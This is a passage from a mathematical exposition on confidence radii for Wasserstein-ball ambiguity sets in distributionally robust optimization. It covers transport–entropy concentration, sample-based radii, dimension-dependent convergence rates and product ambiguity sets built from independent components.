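With D = 1, N = 1000 and δ = 0.05, this radius is 0.197, however many outcomes there are. Suppose each observation is a list of twenty fair coin tosses, and any two different lists are at distance 1. There are 1,048,576 equally likely lists and the sample contains at most 1,000 of them, so W_1(P̂, P) is above 0.999 in every sample. The derivation uses Sanov's theorem, which describes the limit of large N for a fixed set of outcomes. For a finite sample, the bound must keep a factor such as the (N + 1)^k in the method-of-types bound, where k is the number of outcomes.

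### Transport–entropy inequalities

McDiarmid's inequality uses only the diameter. It says nothing about unbounded data, and it is wasteful when observations rarely come near the extremes. Transport–entropy inequalities replace D with a constant C that depends on how P spreads its mass. P satisfies such an inequality for W_1 if

W_1(Q, P)² ≤ C · KL(Q, P) for every distribution Q.

In the literature, this inequality is called T_1(C), and the version with W_2 is called T_2(C). These names are unrelated to the symbol T_p for transport cost. KL(Q, P) measures how unlikely a large sample from P is to look like a sample from Q. The inequality therefore requires that large samples from P rarely look like samples from any Q that is far from P.

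Bounded data always satisfy the W_1 version. Pinsker's inequality bounds the squared total variation distance by KL/2. Since no mass moves further than D, W_1 is at most D times the total variation distance. Combining the two bounds gives C = D²/2.

Katalin Marton discovered in 1986 that these inequalities imply concentration. According to Gozlan and Léonard (2010), in *Transport Inequalities. A Survey*, analysts and probabilists did not notice for ten years. Her argument takes a set A with probability at least one half and the set B of all points at least r away from it. Let P_A and P_B be P restricted to each set and rescaled to total probability 1. Moving P_A onto P_B carries every piece of mass at least r. Going through P, and using KL(P_A, P) = ln(1/P(A)),

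r ≤ W_1(P_A, P) + W_1(P, P_B) ≤ √(C ln 2) + √( C ln(1/P(B)) ).

Solving for P(B) gives, for r above √(C ln 2),

P(B) ≤ exp( −(r − √(C ln 2))² / C ).

The probability of landing far from A therefore falls off like the tail of a normal distribution.

Sergey Bobkov and Friedrich Götze later found an equivalent condition that uses means directly. The W_1 inequality holds exactly when E[exp(θ(f − E[f]))] ≤ exp(Cθ²/4) for every number θ and every function f whose slope never exceeds 1. Markov's inequality, with the best choice of θ, then gives Pr( f − E[f] ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−t²/C).

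This concerns a single observation, whereas W_1(P̂, P) depends on all N. A second argument of Marton's carries the inequality from single factors to a product. For two independent factors with constants C_1 and C_2, move the first coordinate to its target and then the second, given the first. KL splits into two parts, K_1 and K_2, that match these two moves, and the total distance is at most

√(C_1K_1) + √(C_2K_2) ≤ √( (C_1 + C_2)(K_1 + K_2) ).

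The constants therefore add up, as Gozlan and Léonard, in *A large deviation approach to some transportation cost inequalities*, report for any number of factors. A sample of N observations has constant NC, if the distance between two samples is the sum of the distances between corresponding observations. Measured that way, W_1(P̂, P) has a slope of at most 1/N, so

Pr( W_1(P̂, P) ≥ E[W_1(P̂, P)] + t ) ≤ exp(−Nt²/C).

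For C = D²/2, this is exactly the bound from McDiarmid's inequality.

The gain comes when the data are unbounded. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ has C = 2σ², by an inequality that Michel Talagrand proved in 1996. For any distribution on the line with C = 2, each tail satisfies Pr( ξ − E[ξ] ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−t²/2), so the integral of √(F(1 − F)) is at most 2.52 and E[W_1] is at most 2.52/√N. With N = 1000 and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.157, of which 0.080 comes from the mean and 0.077 from the deviation. This radius requires no limit on the range of the data.

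Boissard treats more general spaces in the same two stages, first the deviation and then the mean. He also shows that a weaker form of the inequality, which holds whenever P has a finite exponential moment, is enough. His bound for distributions that satisfy the W_1 inequality is C_t exp(−Nt²/(8C)), where C_t is the number of small balls needed to cover a set of functions with slope at most 1. The bound is computable in principle, but in d dimensions his estimate of C_t grows roughly like the exponential of (1/t)^d.

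The difficulty in practice is C, because no sample can establish it. Like D, it must come from outside knowledge. If a one-in-a-million outcome lies 1,000 units from all the others, which are close together, then C is at least about 72,000, yet 99.9% of samples of 1,000 observations would not include that outcome.

When the W_2 version holds, it gives stronger results than the W_1 version. A product of factors keeps the largest of their constants instead of the sum, and W_2(P̂, P) exceeds its mean by at most √(C ln(1/δ)/N). This bound is 0.077 for C = 2 and shrinks as N^(−1/2), compared with N^(−1/4) for bounded data in general. A coin cannot satisfy the W_2 version for any C, because changing a fair coin's probability of heads by a small h gives W_2² = h but a KL of only about 2h². The condition therefore rules out the kind of gap that made the W_2 radius on [0, 1] so large.

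### A radius computed from the sample itself

All the radii so far are fixed before the analyst sees any data, so they must be large enough for the least favourable P. Figueiredo, Adams and Laurenti (2026), in *Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance*, let the radius depend on the sample. It can be much smaller if most of the data fall in a few small regions. They assume that the observations are independent draws from P and lie in a known bounded set, but assume nothing about the shape of P. The ball's centre is a distribution on M points, where M is usually far smaller than N.

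The method has five steps.

1. Set aside a separate training sample. Apply k-means clustering, which groups nearby points around central ones, to find M − 1 representative points.
2. Draw a cell around each representative point. The cell contains the locations that are closer to that point than to any other representative and also within a cut-off distance, which the training sample determines. Everything else in the bounded set forms cell M, with the centre of the set as its representative.
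3. Count how many of the N fresh observations fall in each cell. The centre of the ball puts each cell's share of the sample on its representative point.
4. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each cell's true probability. This is an exact confidence interval for a proportion, and each of its two limits fails with probability at most δ/(2M). All 2M limits therefore hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.
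5. Find the cell probabilities within those intervals that make the cost of transport to the centre as large as possible. The p-th root of that cost is the radius.

In the last step, the optimal plan can't be computed because P is unknown. Figueiredo and colleagues instead use a plan that leaves as much mass as possible in its own cell, and they count every move as the greatest distance from any point of the starting cell to the destination's representative. The optimal plan's total can't exceed the total calculated this way, so the radius is valid. Finding the maximum is a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which standard software exists. The program's size depends on M but not on N.

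The paper sets the upper limit of an interval to 1 when a cell contains one observation, but "one observation" is probably a misprint for "all N observations". The training sample must be separate from the data being counted, because the intervals are valid only if the analyst chose the cells without looking at the counts.

The intervals limit how much unexplored regions can add to T_2. With the values from one of the paper's experiments (N = 125,064, M = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁶), a cell with no observations can have a true probability of at most 0.015%. Even moving that much probability across the full diagonal of a 50-dimensional unit cube would add less than 0.008 to T_2.

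In their experiments, Figueiredo and colleagues compare their radii with Fournier's bound on the mean plus a deviation term, which they describe as the bound in common use. The table gives their W_2 radii, with δ = 10⁻⁶ and M = 100, for three real data sets in cubes of side 1: Emissions (gas turbine measurements), MiniBooNE (particle physics) and OCTMNIST (medical images). The last column gives half the cube's diagonal. A ball of this radius around the cube's centre contains every distribution in the cube, so computing it requires no data.

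| Data set | d | N | Earlier bound | New bound | Faster version | Radius with no data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 11 | 31,733 | 2.96 | 0.76 | 1.03 | 1.66 |
| MiniBooNE | 50 | 125,064 | 11.77 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 3.54 |
| OCTMNIST | 784 | 92,477 | 58.87 | 6.92 | 8.66 | 14.00 |

The new bound for MiniBooNE is 22 times smaller than the earlier one, but the earlier one exceeds the diagonal of the cube, 7.07, and so excludes no distribution on the cube. A fairer comparison is with the radius available without data. The new bound is almost seven times smaller than that radius for MiniBooNE and about half of it for the other two datasets. The deviation term in the earlier bound is also √2 times larger than McDiarmid's inequality requires, though correcting it would still leave the MiniBooNE bound above 11.

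The faster version replaces the program with one that has a single integer variable. Figueiredo and colleagues say its bounds are typically within 10–30% of the original ones, but in the table they exceed them by 25% to 55%. The faster version finished within minutes for the largest M they tried, while the original often hit a ten-minute limit, starting at about M = 100 in two dimensions.

In tests on artificial data from normal distributions cut off at the edges of the cube, the new radius fell as the variance fell, while the earlier bound stayed the same. In 100 dimensions, the new radius was up to nine times smaller than the earlier bound for normal distributions and nearly four times smaller for uniform ones. The earlier bound was smaller only in very low dimensions with extremely large samples.

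Increasing the number of cells, M, makes each cell narrower, so mass that stays in its own cell adds less to the radius, but each cell then contains fewer observations and has a relatively wider interval. In the comparison across dimensions, Figueiredo and colleagues tried values of M from 5 to 1,000 and kept the one with the smallest radius. This search has a negligible effect on coverage at δ = 10⁻⁶, but an analyst working at δ = 0.05 should divide δ by the number of values tried.

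They also prove that the radius shrinks to zero as N and M grow together, but the proof requires cells no wider than a constant divided by M. In two or more dimensions, M such cells cannot cover most of a distribution that has a density, so the proof does not apply to such distributions.

For a single bounded variable, DKW remains the better choice. With 1,000 observations spread evenly over ten equal cells of [0, 1] and δ = 0.05, the new method gives a W_1 radius of about 0.12, nearly three times the 0.043 from DKW.

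## How dimension and heavy tails enlarge the radius

The radii computed so far require either a known bounded set or a transport–entropy constant that an analyst cannot establish from a sample. Fournier and Guillin's theorem requires only a condition on how fast the tails of P fall off. It doesn't specify its constants, so it is mainly useful for working out how much more data a smaller radius would require. That amount depends on the dimension, the order p of the distance, and the tails.

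### The theorem

Fournier and Guillin bound the transport cost T_p, which is W_p before taking the p-th root. For every sample size N and every t above 0,

Pr( T_p(P̂, P) ≥ t ) ≤ a(N, t) + b(N, t).

The term a depends on the dimension. It is zero for t above 1, and for t up to 1 it is

- C exp(−cNt²) if p > d/2,
- C exp( −cN (t / ln(2 + 1/t))² ) if p = d/2,
- C exp(−cNt^(d/p)) if p < d/2.

For W_1, these cases correspond to one dimension, two dimensions, and three or more.

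The term b depends on the tails, and Fournier and Guillin give it under three alternative conditions.

| Condition on P | b for t up to 1 | b for t above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| E[exp(γ‖ξ‖^α)] is finite for some α > p and γ > 0 | 0 | C exp(−cNt^(α/p)) |
| E[exp(γ‖ξ‖^α)] is finite for some α < p and γ > 0 | C exp(−c(Nt)^(α′/p)) for any α′ < α | C exp(−c(Nt)^(α/p)) |
| E[‖ξ‖^q] is finite for some q > 2p | CN(Nt)^(−q′/p) for any q′ < q | the same |

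The constants C and c depend on p, d, the tail quantities in the condition, and the choice of α′ or q′.

The tail terms can be understood by treating T_p as roughly an average of ‖ξ‖^p over the sample, as Fournier and Guillin suggest. A single observation can shift that average by t if its ‖ξ‖^p is at least Nt. When only the q-th moment is finite, the chance that one of N observations is this large is of order N(Nt)^(−q/p), which is almost exactly the entry in the last row. When α exceeds p, such an observation is so rare that a small deviation nearly always comes from many moderate errors, which the term a already accounts for.

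The table leaves out the case α = p. Fournier and Guillin say they could treat it, but the result would be more intricate and unsatisfying for small t. The omission matters in practice because it includes normal distributions when p = 2. For a normal distribution, the average of exp(γ‖ξ‖²) is finite if γ is small enough, but it becomes infinite for every γ > 0 if the exponent 2 is replaced by a larger one. An analyst who wants a W_2 ball for normal data can use the second row with α slightly below 2.

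### Cubes within cubes

The proof compares P̂ with P at many scales at once. Suppose first that the data lie in the cube [−1, 1]^d. Cut it into 2^d equal cubes, cut each of those into 2^d smaller ones, and continue. Level ℓ then has 2^(dℓ) cubes, each half as wide as those of the level before.

1. To turn P̂ into P, correct the masses of the largest cubes first, then the masses of the cubes inside them, and so on. Mass moved within a cube travels no further than the cube's diameter, which is proportional to 2^(−ℓ). Let S_ℓ be the sum of |P̂(F) − P(F)| over the cubes F at level ℓ. The total cost is then at most a constant times the sum of 2^(−pℓ) S_ℓ over all levels.
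2. The number of observations in a cube F follows a binomial distribution, so the average size of the error in its share is at most √(P(F)/N). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these errors add up to at most √(2^(dℓ)/N) over the whole level. S_ℓ also never exceeds 2, since both distributions have total mass 1.
3. Adding the levels gives E[T_p] ≤ constant × Σ 2^(−pℓ) min( 2, 2^(dℓ/2)/√N ).

Each level's term in this sum is 2^(d/2 − p) times the previous level's until there are about as many cubes as observations. After that, the terms shrink by a factor of 2^p per level. If p > d/2, the largest cubes contribute most and the sum is of order N^(−1/2). If p < d/2, the level with about N cubes, whose sides are about N^(−1/d), contributes most and the sum is of order N^(−p/d). If p = d/2, roughly ln N levels contribute equally, which produces the logarithm.

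S_ℓ is an L1 distance between distributions on 2^(dℓ) outcomes, so Weissman's inequality for finite outcomes applies at each level. To bound probabilities as well as averages, the analyst can divide t among the levels and add up the failure probabilities. Fournier and Guillin reach a similar bound by replacing N with a Poisson random number, which makes the counts in different cubes independent, and then removing this randomness at the end.

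For unbounded data, the proof divides space into a central cube and a series of shells around it, each twice as wide as the last. It then shrinks every shell to the size of the central cube and applies the argument for bounded data. The tail condition limits how much mass the outer shells can hold.

### Solving for the radius

With α > p, the tail term vanishes for t up to 1, so the analyst sets a(N, t) equal to δ. When p differs from d/2, this gives t = (ln(C/δ)/(cN))^(1/max{d/p, 2}). Taking the p-th root turns the bound on T_p into a radius for W_p:

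ε = ( ln(C/δ) / (cN) )^(1/max{d, 2p}).

For p = 1 this is the formula of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn. It holds once N is at least ln(C/δ)/c, which is the point where ε reaches 1. With fewer observations the second part of the theorem takes over, and the radius is

ε = ( ln(C/δ) / (cN) )^(1/α).

In this regime the tails determine the rate, and the dimension affects only the constants. If α = 2, for instance, cutting the data to a quarter doubles the radius. The threshold between the regimes depends on the units of measurement, because rescaling the data changes C and c.

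When d = 2p, no simple formula solves for t, but t shrinks like ln N/√N. Some logarithmic factor is unavoidable, because Miklós Ajtai, János Komlós and Gábor Tusnády showed in 1984 that W_1 is of order √(ln N/N) for the uniform distribution on a square. Fournier and Guillin do not know whether their ln N can be reduced to √(ln N) for every distribution. A W_1 formula with the exponent 1/max{d, 2}, which Guo also uses, is therefore correct only when d is not 2.

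The table gives the rates for light tails and large N, and the factor by which the sample must grow to halve the radius. For the two rates with a logarithm, this factor assumes a starting sample of N = 1,000.

| d | W_1 radius shrinks as | Data to halve it | W_2 radius shrinks as | Data to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N^(−1/2) | 4 times | N^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| 2 | N^(−1/2) ln N | about 6 times | N^(−1/4) | 16 times |
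| 3 | N^(−1/3) | 8 times | N^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| 4 | N^(−1/4) | 16 times | N^(−1/4) (ln N)^(1/2) | about 37 times |
| 5 | N^(−1/5) | 32 times | N^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| 10 | N^(−1/10) | 1,024 times | N^(−1/10) | 1,024 times |
| 20 | N^(−1/20) | about 1 million times | N^(−1/20) | about 1 million times |

In low dimensions, W_2 has a slower rate because P may have gaps in its support, as can happen on the unit interval, even if its density is smooth on each side of a gap. From five dimensions on, dimension slows convergence more than gaps do, and the two distances have the same rate.

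Here d is the number of values in a whole observation. *Convergence of Adapted Empirical Measures on R^d* (Acciaio and Hou, 2023) instead uses d for the number of values at each time step, so a path with T steps has dimension dT. A year of monthly values for three prices has dimension 36.

Acciaio and Hou also distinguish inequalities for the distance itself from inequalities for its deviation from its mean. Fournier and Guillin's theorem bounds the distance itself, whereas the bounded-data radii in the previous section combined McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds the deviation, with a separate bound on the mean. Separating the two terms shows that the mean is the part of the radius that is hard to reduce. In the five-dimensional unit cube with N = 1,000, the radius was 0.56, of which the bound on the mean accounted for 0.525. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the radius only to 0.59,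 and no increase in δ could bring it below 0.525.

### A missing root

T_p and W_p are the same when p = 1. For any larger p, reading the theorem as a bound on W_p makes the exponent p times too large, so the radius shrinks too fast.

For a fair coin, for example, T_2 between the sample and the coin is the error in the share of heads, which averages 0.0126 for 1,000 tosses and 0.00126 for 100,000. The corresponding values of W_2 are the square roots, 0.112 and 0.036. Using 100 times as much data cuts T_2 by a factor of 10 but W_2 by a factor of only about 3.2.

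The November 2024 revision of the Wasserstein tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues contains this error. The tutorial defines W_p with the root, but it gives the W_p ball a radius of

( ln(c₁/δ) / (c₂N) )^(min{p/d, 1/2}),

with the exponent p/α for small samples. The correct exponents are 1/max{d, 2p} and 1/α. The tutorial adds that halving the radius takes 2^(d/p) times the data when d is above 2p, where the correct multiple is 2^d. For a W_2 ball in ten dimensions, the difference is between 32 times and 1,024 times.

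No choice of constants makes the printed formula correct for p = 2. For the coin, it gives ε = √(K/N), where K = ln(c₁/δ)/c₂ does not depend on N. The ball then contains the fair coin only if the share of heads is within K/N of 1/2, which means the number of heads is within K of N/2. But the number of heads typically differs from N/2 by an amount that grows like √N, so coverage falls as N grows. With K = 10, coverage is about 96% for 100 tosses, 17% for 10,000 and 2% for a million. The tutorial's formula is correct for p = 1, so W_1 balls are unaffected.

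The tutorial's tail condition, α > p, is correct for this form of the theorem, so even the corrected formula doesn't cover normal data when p = 2.

### What heavy tails cost

If P satisfies only one of the two weaker tail conditions, the analyst can give each of the terms a and b half of the failure probability, solve for two radii, and use the larger. The dimension radius is the one above, with δ/2 in place of δ. With a finite q-th moment, the tail radius is approximately

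(2C/δ)^(1/q) N^(−(1/p − 1/q)).

Because q exceeds 2p, this shrinks faster than N^(−1/(2p)), and therefore faster than the dimension radius. With enough data, heavy tails of this kind do not change the rate at which the radius shrinks with N.

Heavy tails make the radius grow much faster as the required confidence rises. Cutting δ by a factor of 100 multiplies the tail radius by 100^(1/q), which is about 4.6 for q = 3. Under the exponential condition with α < p, the growth lies in between. The tail radius is about (ln(2C/δ)/c)^(1/α)/N^(1/p), so for p = 1 and α = ½ it grows with the square of ln(2C/δ). If δ is very small or the sample is small, the tail radius may be the larger of the two.

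If the distribution has a finite q-th moment only for some q between p and 2p, the concentration theorem doesn't apply. Fournier and Guillin's bound on the mean still applies, with an extra term of order N^(−(q−p)/q). Markov's inequality converts this bound to a radius of (E[T_p]/δ)^(1/p). For W_1 and δ = 0.05, the radius is 20 times the bound on the mean.

The extra term reflects extreme outcomes that the sample has missed. For example, suppose the size of an insurance claim exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5) for every x above 1, so it has a finite mean but infinite variance. One claim in 1,000 exceeds 100, so about 37% of samples of 1,000 contain none that large. In those samples, the mass that P has above 100 must move down to 100 or below, which alone contributes 0.2 to W_1. With 8,000 claims, the same argument applies to claims above 400, and the contribution is 0.1. Halving this part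 of the error therefore requires eight times the data, compared with four times for a light-tailed quantity in one dimension.

In high dimensions, heavy tails affect the rate less because it is already slow. For W_1 and d of at least 3, the extra term dominates the mean only if q is below d/(d − 1). In ten dimensions that threshold is about 1.11, so many distributions with infinite variance have the same N^(−1/10) rate as bounded data, though with larger constants.

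### Why N points cannot fill a cube

Better proofs cannot remove the N^(−1/d) rate for an empirical centre. Fournier and Guillin show this by dividing a cube into roughly N smaller ones. N uniform observations leave a large share of the smaller cubes empty, and much of the mass in an empty cube is at least of order N^(−1/d) from every observation.

A calculation with volumes gives an explicit limit. Let P be uniform on the unit cube, and let the distance between two points be their largest difference in any coordinate. The points within r of one observation fill a volume of at most (2r)^d, so at most N(2r)^d of P's mass lies within r of any observation. All the remaining mass has to travel further than r. Integrating over r gives

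W_1(P̂, P) ≥ ½ · d/(d + 1) · N^(−1/d).

This limit holds in every sample and for any other distribution on N points, including one chosen with full knowledge of P. Kuhn and colleagues cite the same rate from the theory of optimal quantization, which studies how well a few points can represent a distribution. They conclude that, up to a constant, the empirical distribution is as good a centre as any other N-point distribution.

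For d = 10 and N = 1,000, the limit is 0.228, so a ball of radius 0.2 around the sample never contains the uniform distribution. A single point at the centre of the cube, which requires no data, is 0.455 away from the uniform distribution. A thousand observations can therefore at most halve the distance, and halving it again would take about a million.

| Dimension d | Fewest observations for which W_1 can be as low as 0.1 |
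|---|---|
| 3 | 53 |
| 5 | 1,256 |
| 10 | 3.8 million |
| 20 | 36 trillion |

The coverage radius must be at least as large as this distance and is usually larger. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) argues that the radius shrinks too slowly even in moderate dimensions. The table supports this in about ten or more dimensions, though the rate is hardly a problem in three.

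The limit does not apply to a smoothed, continuous centre if the analyst assumes that P has a smooth density. The next section covers another way to avoid the limit, which is to use independence between components.

### Data with fewer degrees of freedom

The uniform distribution is a hard case because it puts mass in every small cube. Suppose instead that P is supported on a smooth surface of dimension k inside the d-dimensional space. At level ℓ, the surface meets only about 2^(kℓ) of the 2^(dℓ) cubes. The other cubes contain no observations and add nothing to S_ℓ, so k replaces d in the sum over levels. The mean of W_1 is therefore of order N^(−1/k) when k ≥ 3.

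Jonathan Weed and Francis Bach developed this idea in a 2019 paper. Their dimension resembles the covering dimension in the previous section but can ignore a small share of P's mass. They show that when this dimension is above 2p, it sets the rate at which the mean of W_p shrinks. The coordinates used to record the data then affect only the constants. Fournier and Guillin report an earlier and weaker result for singular distributions, which put all their mass on a set of zero volume. They show that for these distributions, when p is below d/2, the mean of T_p shrinks faster than N^(−p/d), but they do not say how much faster.

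Suppose twenty sensors record a machine whose state depends on three quantities, such as speed, load and temperature. Without noise, the readings lie on a three-dimensional surface. Halving the W_1 radius then takes about eight times as much data, whereas at the general rate for twenty dimensions it would take about a million times as much.

Real sensors also have noise, which spreads the readings into all twenty dimensions. Weed and Bach show that the fast rate can still hold until the sample is large enough to reveal the finer structure. If noise moves each reading by at most σ, the noisy sample is within σ of the noiseless sample, and the noisy distribution is within σ of the noiseless one. By the triangle inequality, W_1(P̂, P) is then at most 2σ more than it would be without noise. With σ = 0.01, the slow rate matters only if an analyst wants a radius of about 0.02 or less.

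To use the faster rate, the analyst needs a reason, such as the physics of the machine, to believe that P has this structure. The constants also depend on the size and shape of the surface, so knowing k is not enough to compute the radius. For bounded data, the sample-based method of Figueiredo and colleagues can benefit from this structure without an estimate of k.

### The size of the constants

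Fournier and Guillin do give one constant explicitly. They define a multiscale distance, which is a weighted sum of the S_ℓ and never exceeds 1 on the cube from −1 to 1. T_p is at most this distance times

2^(p(1+d/2)) (2^p + 1)/(2^p − 1).

In ten dimensions this factor is 192 for p = 1 and about 6,800 for p = 2.

Much of that size comes from an overestimate of the cube's diameter, whose p-th power appears in the factor. The paper gives the diameter as 2^(1+d/2), which is 64 in ten dimensions, but the correct value is 2√d, or about 6.3. The theorem remains valid because overestimating the diameter only loosens the bound. Using the correct diameter reduces the factor to 19 for p = 1 and 67 for p = 2.

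Even with this correction, the cube argument does not give a usable radius. For p = 1 and d = 10, adding up the levels bounds the mean of W_1 by 7.3 when N is a million, more than the cube's diameter. When N is a billion, the bound is 3.7, still above the radius of 3.2 that requires no data. For bounded data, Fournier's later constants are much better.

For unbounded data, the theorem gives no values for C and c. If an analyst sets them to 1, or chooses them so that the radius looks reasonable, the radius will shrink at the right rate as N grows, but the theorem will not guarantee its coverage.

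## Building the ambiguity set from independent components

The volume limit restricts how close a centre with N points can come to the true distribution. If the K components of an observation are independent, an analyst can recombine the same data into a centre with up to N^K points, which has a far smaller limit. The radius then depends on how hard it is to learn each component separately, rather than on the dimension d of the whole observation.

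### One ball for each component

Chaouach, Boskos and Oomen (2022) introduced the construction in *Uncertain uncertainty in data-driven stochastic optimization*, and *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* develops its theory. Suppose the true distribution is a product P = P_1 ⊗ … ⊗ P_K of independent components, where component k has dimension d_k. The procedure has five steps.

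1. Split the data table into K columns, one for each component. Let P̂_k be the empirical distribution of column k.
2. Choose a failure probability δ_k for each component, so that together they allow an overall failure probability of δ.
3. For each column, compute a radius ε_k at which the ball around P̂_k contains P_k with probability at least 1 − δ_k. Any valid radius for a sample of that dimension will do.
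4. Take the product empirical distribution P̂⊗ = P̂_1 ⊗ … ⊗ P̂_K as the centre.
5. Take as the ambiguity set all products Q_1 ⊗ … ⊗ Q_K in which W_p(Q_k, P̂_k) ≤ ε_k for every k.

This set is the Wasserstein hyperrectangle. Each component has its own limit, much as each side of a rectangle has its own length.

Suppose a shop records its number of customers and the rainfall at a distant farm on three days, giving the pairs (20, 0), (35, 4) and (50, 9). The ordinary empirical distribution gives each pair a weight of 1/3. The product centre gives a weight of 1/9 to each of the nine combinations of the recorded values, including (20, 9) and (50, 0), which the shop never observed. If the two quantities are independent, the unobserved pairs are as informative as the recorded ones.

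The data need not come in complete rows. Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2025) note in *Tractable reformulations of DRO problems over structured optimal transport ambiguity sets* that an analyst may collect the components separately, with a different number of observations for each. If one component is easier to measure, the analyst can collect more observations of it and give it a much smaller radius than the others.

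*Structured ambiguity sets* suggests using the method for inputs at separate points of a network or for robots subject to independent disturbances. Independent components can also come from a causal model. Ehyaei and colleagues build their ambiguity set from the model's independent noise terms and map it back to the observed variables.

### Why the confidences multiply

Whether the k-th ball contains P_k depends only on column k, because W_p(P̂_k, P_k) is a function of the N values in that column. The rows are independent draws and the components within each row are independent, so all NK entries of the table are independent of one another. Functions of separate groups of independent variables are themselves independent. The K coverage events are therefore independent, and

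Pr( every ball covers ) = Pr( ball 1 covers ) × … × Pr( ball K covers ) ≥ (1 − δ_1) × … × (1 − δ_K).

When every ball covers, P is a product whose components all lie within their limits, so the hyperrectangle contains P.

With equal failure probabilities, the product equals 1 − δ if

δ_k = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/K).

The union bound, which adds the failure probabilities, gives δ_k = δ/K instead. For K = 10 and δ = 0.05, this lowers δ_k from 0.00512 to 0.00500. For a variable on [0, 1] with N = 1000, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) radius then rises from 0.0546 to 0.0547. *Structured ambiguity sets* uses the union bound in its main theorem on radii, which makes the radii only slightly larger, and gives each component a share of δ in proportion to its dimension.

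Dividing δ among many components also increases each radius only slightly, because the radius depends on the logarithm of 1/δ_k. The DKW radius for one variable with δ = 0.05 is 0.043. It rises to 0.055 if the variable is one of ten and to 0.064 if it is one of a hundred. Multiplying the confidences, which independence allows, therefore gains little. The main benefit of independence is that the analyst can use the product centre.

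### How the radii combine

To compare the hyperrectangle with an ordinary ball, the analyst needs the distance between two product distributions. Let ρ_k be the distance used for component k, and suppose the cost of moving a unit of mass is the sum of ρ_k^p over the components. For p = 1 this corresponds to the ℓ1 distance, which adds the differences in all coordinates. For p = 2 it corresponds to the ordinary Euclidean distance. For any products Q and P,

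W_p(Q, P)^p = W_p(Q_1, P_1)^p + … + W_p(Q_K, P_K)^p.

The proof has two halves.

1. Take the best transport plan for each component and use the plans independently of one another. Together they turn Q into P, and the total cost is the sum of the separate costs. The left side is therefore at most the right side.
2. Now take any plan that turns Q into P and look only at component k. What remains is a plan that turns Q_k into P_k, so it costs at least W_p(Q_k, P_k)^p. Adding over k shows that the left side is at least the right side.

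The second half holds for any two distributions, but the first requires both to be product distributions. For example, two fair coins that always land on the same face have the same marginals as two independent fair coins, so the right side is zero. But the W_1 distance between the two joint distributions is 0.5, because half the mass must move from matching faces to different ones.

It follows that every distribution in the hyperrectangle lies in a ball around P̂⊗ with radius

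ε = ( ε_1^p + … + ε_K^p )^(1/p).

The radii add for W_1 with the ℓ1 distance, and they combine as √(ε_1² + … + ε_K²) for W_2 with the Euclidean distance. If all K radii equal ε_1, the totals are Kε_1 and √K·ε_1. These totals are not directly comparable, because the diameter of the space also grows by factors of K and √K respectively. For other combinations of distance and p, *Structured ambiguity sets* gives an extra factor that is at most a power of K and does not depend on N.

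The component with the slowest rate determines how fast ε shrinks. Let d_max be the largest of the dimensions d_k. For bounded data, the rate is N^(−1/max{d_max, 2p}), with an extra logarithmic factor when d_max = 2p. Halving a W_1 radius for a twelve-dimensional observation ordinarily takes 4,096 times as much data. If the observation consists of four independent blocks of three dimensions each, it takes eight times as much. If one block has nine dimensions and the other three have one each, it takes 512 times as much.

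### Ten coordinates on the unit interval

Suppose an observation consists of ten independent numbers between 0 and 1, and the analyst wants a W_1 ball for the ℓ1 distance with δ = 0.05. With δ_k = 0.00512, the DKW radius for each coordinate is 0.0546 for N = 1000 and 0.00546 for N = 100,000. Adding the ten radii gives a ball radius of 0.55 for the smaller sample and 0.055 for the larger. These radii are valid for every product distribution on the cube and contain no unknown constants.

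The ordinary empirical distribution cannot come this close to the uniform distribution. The volume argument from the previous section also works for the ℓ1 distance, except that the points within r of a given point now fill a volume of at most (2r)^10/10!. The bound on the share of mass within r of any of N points then reaches 1 at

R = ½ (10!/N)^(1/10).

Integrating the share of mass beyond r, from r = 0 to R, gives

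W_1 ≥ (10/11) R.

For N = 1000, R is 1.135 and the limit is 1.03. For N = 100,000, R is 0.716 and the limit is 0.65.

| W_1 with the ℓ1 distance, ten coordinates | N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Product centre: coverage radius from ten DKW bounds | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Product centre: average distance from the uniform distribution | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Any centre with N points: least distance from the uniform distribution | 1.03 | 0.65 |

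A hundred times as much data cuts the product radius by a factor of 10 but the limit by a factor of only about 1.6. An ordinary empirical distribution would need at least 580,000 observations to come within 0.55 of the uniform distribution, and at least 5.8 quadrillion to come within 0.055.

Both calculations are correct because they concern different centres. With N = 1000, the product centre has up to 10^30 points, for which the volume limit is only 0.002. The error then comes mainly from sampling each coordinate, which shrinks as N^(−1/2), rather than from having too few points to fill the cube.

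The product radius of 0.55 is still more than five times the average distance of 0.10. One reason is that the DKW bound must hold for the least favourable distribution on [0, 1], a fair coin, as well as for the uniform one. The other is that adding the ten radii allows for all ten coordinate distances reaching their radii in the same sample, which almost never happens when the coordinates are independent.

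An analyst can avoid the second problem by bounding the total directly. Changing one entry of the table changes the sum of the ten W_1 distances by at most 1/N. McDiarmid's inequality, applied to all 10N independent entries, shows that the sum exceeds its mean by more than √(10 ln(1/δ)/(2N)) with probability at most δ. The mean is at most 10/(2√N). For N = 1000 the radius is therefore

0.158 + 0.122 = 0.28,

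about half of 0.55, and for N = 100,000 it is 0.028.

The hyperrectangle is sometimes a better choice than this smaller ball, because it limits the error in each coordinate to 0.055, whereas the ball allows an error of 0.28 in a single coordinate. If the loss depends on only one coordinate and its slope is at most 1, the hyperrectangle's worst case is at most 0.055 above the centre's expected loss, while the ball's may be 0.28 above it. If the loss is equally steep in all ten coordinates, the ball usually gives the lower worst case.

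The gain is smaller for W_2. A coordinate on [0, 1] with a W_1 radius of 0.0546 has a W_2 radius of √0.0546, or 0.234, and the ten coordinates together have a radius of 0.74. A similar volume calculation shows that any 1,000 points are at a W_2 distance of at least 0.42 from the uniform distribution. This lower bound is below 0.74, so it doesn't show that independence helps at this sample size. With 100,000 observations, it does, because the product radius is 0.23 and the lower bound is 0.26.

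### Ten independent coins

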